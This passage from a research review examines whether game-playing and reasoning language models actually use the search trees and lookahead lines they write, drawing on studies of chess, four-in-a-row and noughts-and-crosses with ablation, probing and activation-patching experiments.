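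Ye and colleagues trained further versions on different kinds of future to find out where the gain comes from, and measured how often each chose Stockfish's move. Accuracy was 22.1% without any future, 22.7% with random moves and random positions, 39.5% with random moves and the positions they really lead to, and 41.3% with Stockfish's moves and the correct positions. About nine tenths of the gain therefore doesn't depend on learning good continuations. This may be because even a random line begins with the true position after the first move, so the network learns to produce the board that its own move leads to. Futures made up only of moves reduced accuracy to 15.1%.

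Ye and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer to write the same sequences from left to right. It writes the first move before the future, so the written future cannot influence that move. Its accuracy still rose from 22.1% to 27.4%, which they attribute to the additional pairs of positions and best moves in its training data. Training on futures can therefore improve play even if the network does not use the futures it writes.

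Ye and colleagues' comparisons are all between separately trained networks, with different training data, numbers of layers or numbers of rounds. More layers helped considerably and more rounds helped a little, which is consistent with the first move and the continuation influencing each other but doesn't isolate that influence. A causal test would keep one trained network fixed, force a different reply into the sequence while the first move was still blank, and see whether the first move changed.

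The later moves are also unreliable. The first move was almost always legal, but the fourth was legal only about half the time. That is far above the 1.6% expected from random choice. The predictions improved with more training data.

### A tree written out branch by branch

DiffuSearch writes one line, but Google DeepMind has trained a language model to write a whole search tree. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) started with a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer trained only on text records of board games. For any chess position, it can list the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then name the best move. They then fine-tuned it on search trees written as text, with Stockfish's evaluations of the positions.

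The prompt sets the tree's breadth, which is the number of moves the model should follow from each position, and its depth, which is how many moves ahead it should go. The model first writes its estimates for the current position. It then takes the most promising moves, writes out the position after each, estimates the replies, and passes the results back up the tree before naming its final choice. With a breadth of 4 and a depth of 2, the largest tree tested in play, it follows four first moves and up to four replies to each, for up to 20 future positions. In a sample of 5,980 positions, the tree had the requested shape 99.6% of the time.

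Schultz and colleagues call this internal search because no outside program controls it. But the model writes the lines out as text, which takes thousands of forward passes, so this differs from search inside a single forward pass.

Without a written tree, the model has an estimated chess rating of 2875 if it scores each move by its most likely outcome, and 2923 if it uses the average over possible outcomes. When it writes a tree, its rating rises with the tree's size. These games ended as soon as one side was 12 pawns ahead, because the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in won positions. The results are therefore not strictly comparable with the other ratings. When a separate program ran the search instead, calling the model on up to 2,000 positions per move, the rating reached 3209.

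In one example, the model's first estimates favour a move to d6. After writing out its three best candidates one step further, it switches to a capture on g6, the only winning move. Comparing the lines appears to have changed the decision. But a larger tree also gives the model more runs before it answers, so some of the improvement could come from the extra computation rather than from the content of the branches.

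Because the estimates are written as text, researchers could test whether the model uses its tree by editing them. Suppose the model has written that move A leaves it with a 40% chance of winning after the best reply and move B with 55%, and is about to choose B. If researchers changed the 40% to 65%, a model that uses its tree should switch to A. Changing an estimate deep in an irrelevant branch should make no difference. In their main experiments, Schultz and colleagues vary the size of the tree but do not edit its contents.

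The order in which a model writes out branches also doesn't show whether it processes them in parallel. Text can only list moves one after another, so a tree of 20 positions looks serial whatever happens inside the network. When the model writes its estimate for the first move, its activations may or may not already contain information about several others. Similarly, a model that writes only one line may have rejected others without writing them out.

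### Recovering a tree from ordinary reasoning

Most language models have not learned a fixed format for search trees, but reasoning models write long passages of ordinary text before they answer, proposing moves, considering possible replies and returning to earlier ideas. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns such passages into trees to find out which parts of the trees predict the model's move.

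The study used a version of four-in-a-row on a board of 4 by 9 squares. Unlike in Connect Four, a player can place a piece on any empty square. The game is less common online than chess, so models are less likely to have memorized good moves. In a tournament, 27 models played each other four times, for a total of 1,404 games. Thirteen of the models return only a summary of their reasoning or none, so the analysis covers the other 14, including DeepSeek-R1 and several Qwen3 models. These 14 produced 9,696 passages of reasoning.

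Chen and colleagues gave each passage to GPT-5 and asked it to extract every move that the player had explicitly considered. These moves form a tree, with first moves at the first level, the opponent's replies at the second, and so on. If a model wrote that it could play (2,4), that the opponent might answer at (1,3) or (2,2), and that (0,3) was another option, the tree would have two first moves, one with two replies and one with none. A program that collected every coordinate would not work, because models also name squares when they describe the board. Such a program found 18.1 coordinates per passage, while a human reader marked 6.3 moves.

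The extraction seems accurate enough for computing averages. In 140 passages that a person also transcribed, the extracted tree was identical to the person's in 75% of cases, and most of the other pairs differed only slightly. The two trees had the same maximum depth in 98.6% of passages and the same number of first moves in 87.9%.

### Breadth, depth and winning

Chen and colleagues define breadth as the number of first moves in the tree and depth as the length of its longest line. The average depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 moves across models, with a mean of 1.78. Many lines therefore ended before the player's second turn.

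Models that wrote larger trees tended to win more often. When Chen and colleagues used the trees' breadth and depth together to predict win rate, breadth had a coefficient of 0.075 (p = 0.0025) and depth had one of −0.015 (p = 0.82), so depth did not significantly improve the prediction once breadth was included.

Depth may still be useful. With only 14 models, those figures imply a standard error of about 0.065 for the depth coefficient, so its true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.16 and 0.13, a range that includes the coefficient for breadth. Breadth and depth also tend to rise together, which makes their effects hard to separate. GPT-OSS-120B ran at two levels of reasoning effort, which allows a comparison within one model. It wrote larger trees and won more often at the higher level, but the setting changes all of the written reasoning, not only the tree.

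Human players seem to differ from language models. Van Opheusden and colleagues estimated in 2023 that people playing the same game look four to six moves ahead, and that experts look further than beginners. They got these depths by fitting a model of search to people's moves, whereas Chen and colleagues counted moves in text. The difference in depth may therefore partly reflect the method, since people can consider lines without saying so, and a language model might too.

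### Whether the deeper moves predict the choice

A model could write out long lines of play and still choose its move by evaluating only the position right after it. Suppose move A leads to a position that looks worth +3 to the player, but the opponent has a reply that reduces it to −2. Move B looks worth +1 and falls to 0 after the best reply. A player who uses the whole tree chooses B, while one who evaluates only the positions after the first moves chooses A.

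Chen and colleagues compared the short-sighted rule with the full-tree rule on each language model's own trees. Both rules used the same scoring formula, which gives points for central pieces and for unfinished rows of two or three. The short-sighted rule predicted the moves better for all 13 language models with enough data. In 1,236 cases only the short-sighted rule predicted the move correctly, and in 512 cases only the full-tree rule did. A third rule, which could mix the two in any proportion, gave the deeper positions almost no weight.

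The written trees are incomplete, which may put the full-tree rule at a disadvantage. If the model follows one first move as far as the opponent's reply but leaves another unexplored, the rule scores the first after the opponent has added a piece and the second before. The explored move will usually score lower, yet the move a model explores most carefully may be the one it goes on to play. The formula can compensate for some of this by giving the threats of the player whose turn it is a different weight from the other player's. The result also held under a different scoring formula, although three models then gave deeper positions some weight, between 0.21 and 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

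### Deleting parts of the reasoning

Even when the tree predicts the move well, the written lines may not have influenced it, because the network may settle on a move early and then write reasons for it. To test for influence, Chen and colleagues deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models, gave each model its shortened text, and asked for a move again. They always removed the paragraphs that announced the decision, since the model could otherwise copy it. The table shows how often the move changed.

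| Removed from the text | Range across the three models |
|---|---|
| Only the announced decision | 0.0–2.1% |
| Also everything about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| Also everything about the longest rejected alternative | 0.0–1.2% |
| Also the chosen move's paragraphs that go beyond the first move | 2.5–4.5% |

The second row shows that the text affects the choice of move. Deleting a rejected alternative hardly changes the choice, but this doesn't show that the model ignored the alternative, because a model that had compared the two moves would also keep its first choice.

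A better test is to delete only the reply that led the model to reject the alternative, as with tempting chess moves that fail because of a single reply. Chen and colleagues came close by removing the deeper paragraphs about the rejected alternative but keeping those about its first move. The choice changed in at most 2.1% of cases. They conclude that the models write deep lines but do not act on them.

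However, the remaining paragraphs may contain the result of the deeper analysis. Suppose a model writes in one paragraph that (2,4) fails because the opponent can answer at (1,3), and in the next that (2,4) is therefore bad. The second paragraph names only the first move, so it is not deleted. The model can then reject (2,4) without rereading the line that led to this conclusion. The experiment shows that the model mostly does not need the deeper line once it has written the conclusion, but the line may still have influenced that conclusion.

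To test whether the model used the line, researchers would have to delete the deep paragraph and let the model rewrite everything after it. Chen and colleagues closed the reasoning and allowed at most 64 further tokens, which left room for little more than the move. If the model used the line, its verdict should change in some of the rewrites. Researchers would also need to let the model rewrite the same passage without the deletion, since its verdict might vary by chance.

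### Correct moves with impossible reasons

A written line can also contain errors that make it an unsound reason for the move. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained three language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to play noughts and crosses. The models wrote reasoning and then a move, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for correct and legal moves in the right format. The strongest model chose a best move in 8.0% of test positions before this training and 75.6% after.

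In one position, X already holds both outer squares of the middle row and wins by taking the centre. The model correctly chose the centre, but wrote that this would win along a diagonal that O had already blocked.

In another example, the model, playing O, wrote that it would take the right-hand square of the middle row, that X would have to block in the centre, and that O could then force a win. But X already occupied the centre and was threatening to complete lines on both remaining empty squares, so O was lost whatever it played. Nagar and Tan count the move as optimal, which is true only because the alternative was no better. An optimal move is weak evidence of a correct plan when several moves are equally good. The strongest model found a best move in 86.9% of positions with more than one best move, but in 62.1% of positions with only one.

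Nagar and Tan therefore rely on internal measurements instead of the written reasoning. A probe on a middle layer identified whose turn it was perfectly, both before and after training. It was much worse at identifying the strategic situation, such as whether the player had to block or could force a win, scoring 0.69 before training and 0.68 after on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They conclude that the models became better at using information already in the prompt and did not develop new strategic concepts.

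An activation patching experiment used 100 pairs of boards that differed in the position of one opposing piece and had different best moves. Replacing the activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 with those from the other board made the model choose the other board's best move in 66 cases, up from 10 without the replacement. Activations from an unrelated board made the model choose that board's move in only 12 cases. The experiment locates information that determines the move, but it replaces all of the layer's activations at the answer position, so it does not isolate the representation of one future move.

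Neither measurement tests the written plans. Nagar and Tan probed activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and they acknowledge that this misses whatever the model builds up while it reasons. None of their probes looked for a specific future move. Researchers could instead probe the activations while the model is writing about one line, to see whether they also contain the next move of a rival line. They could then alter that rival move separately in the activations and in the text, and see which change affects the final choice.
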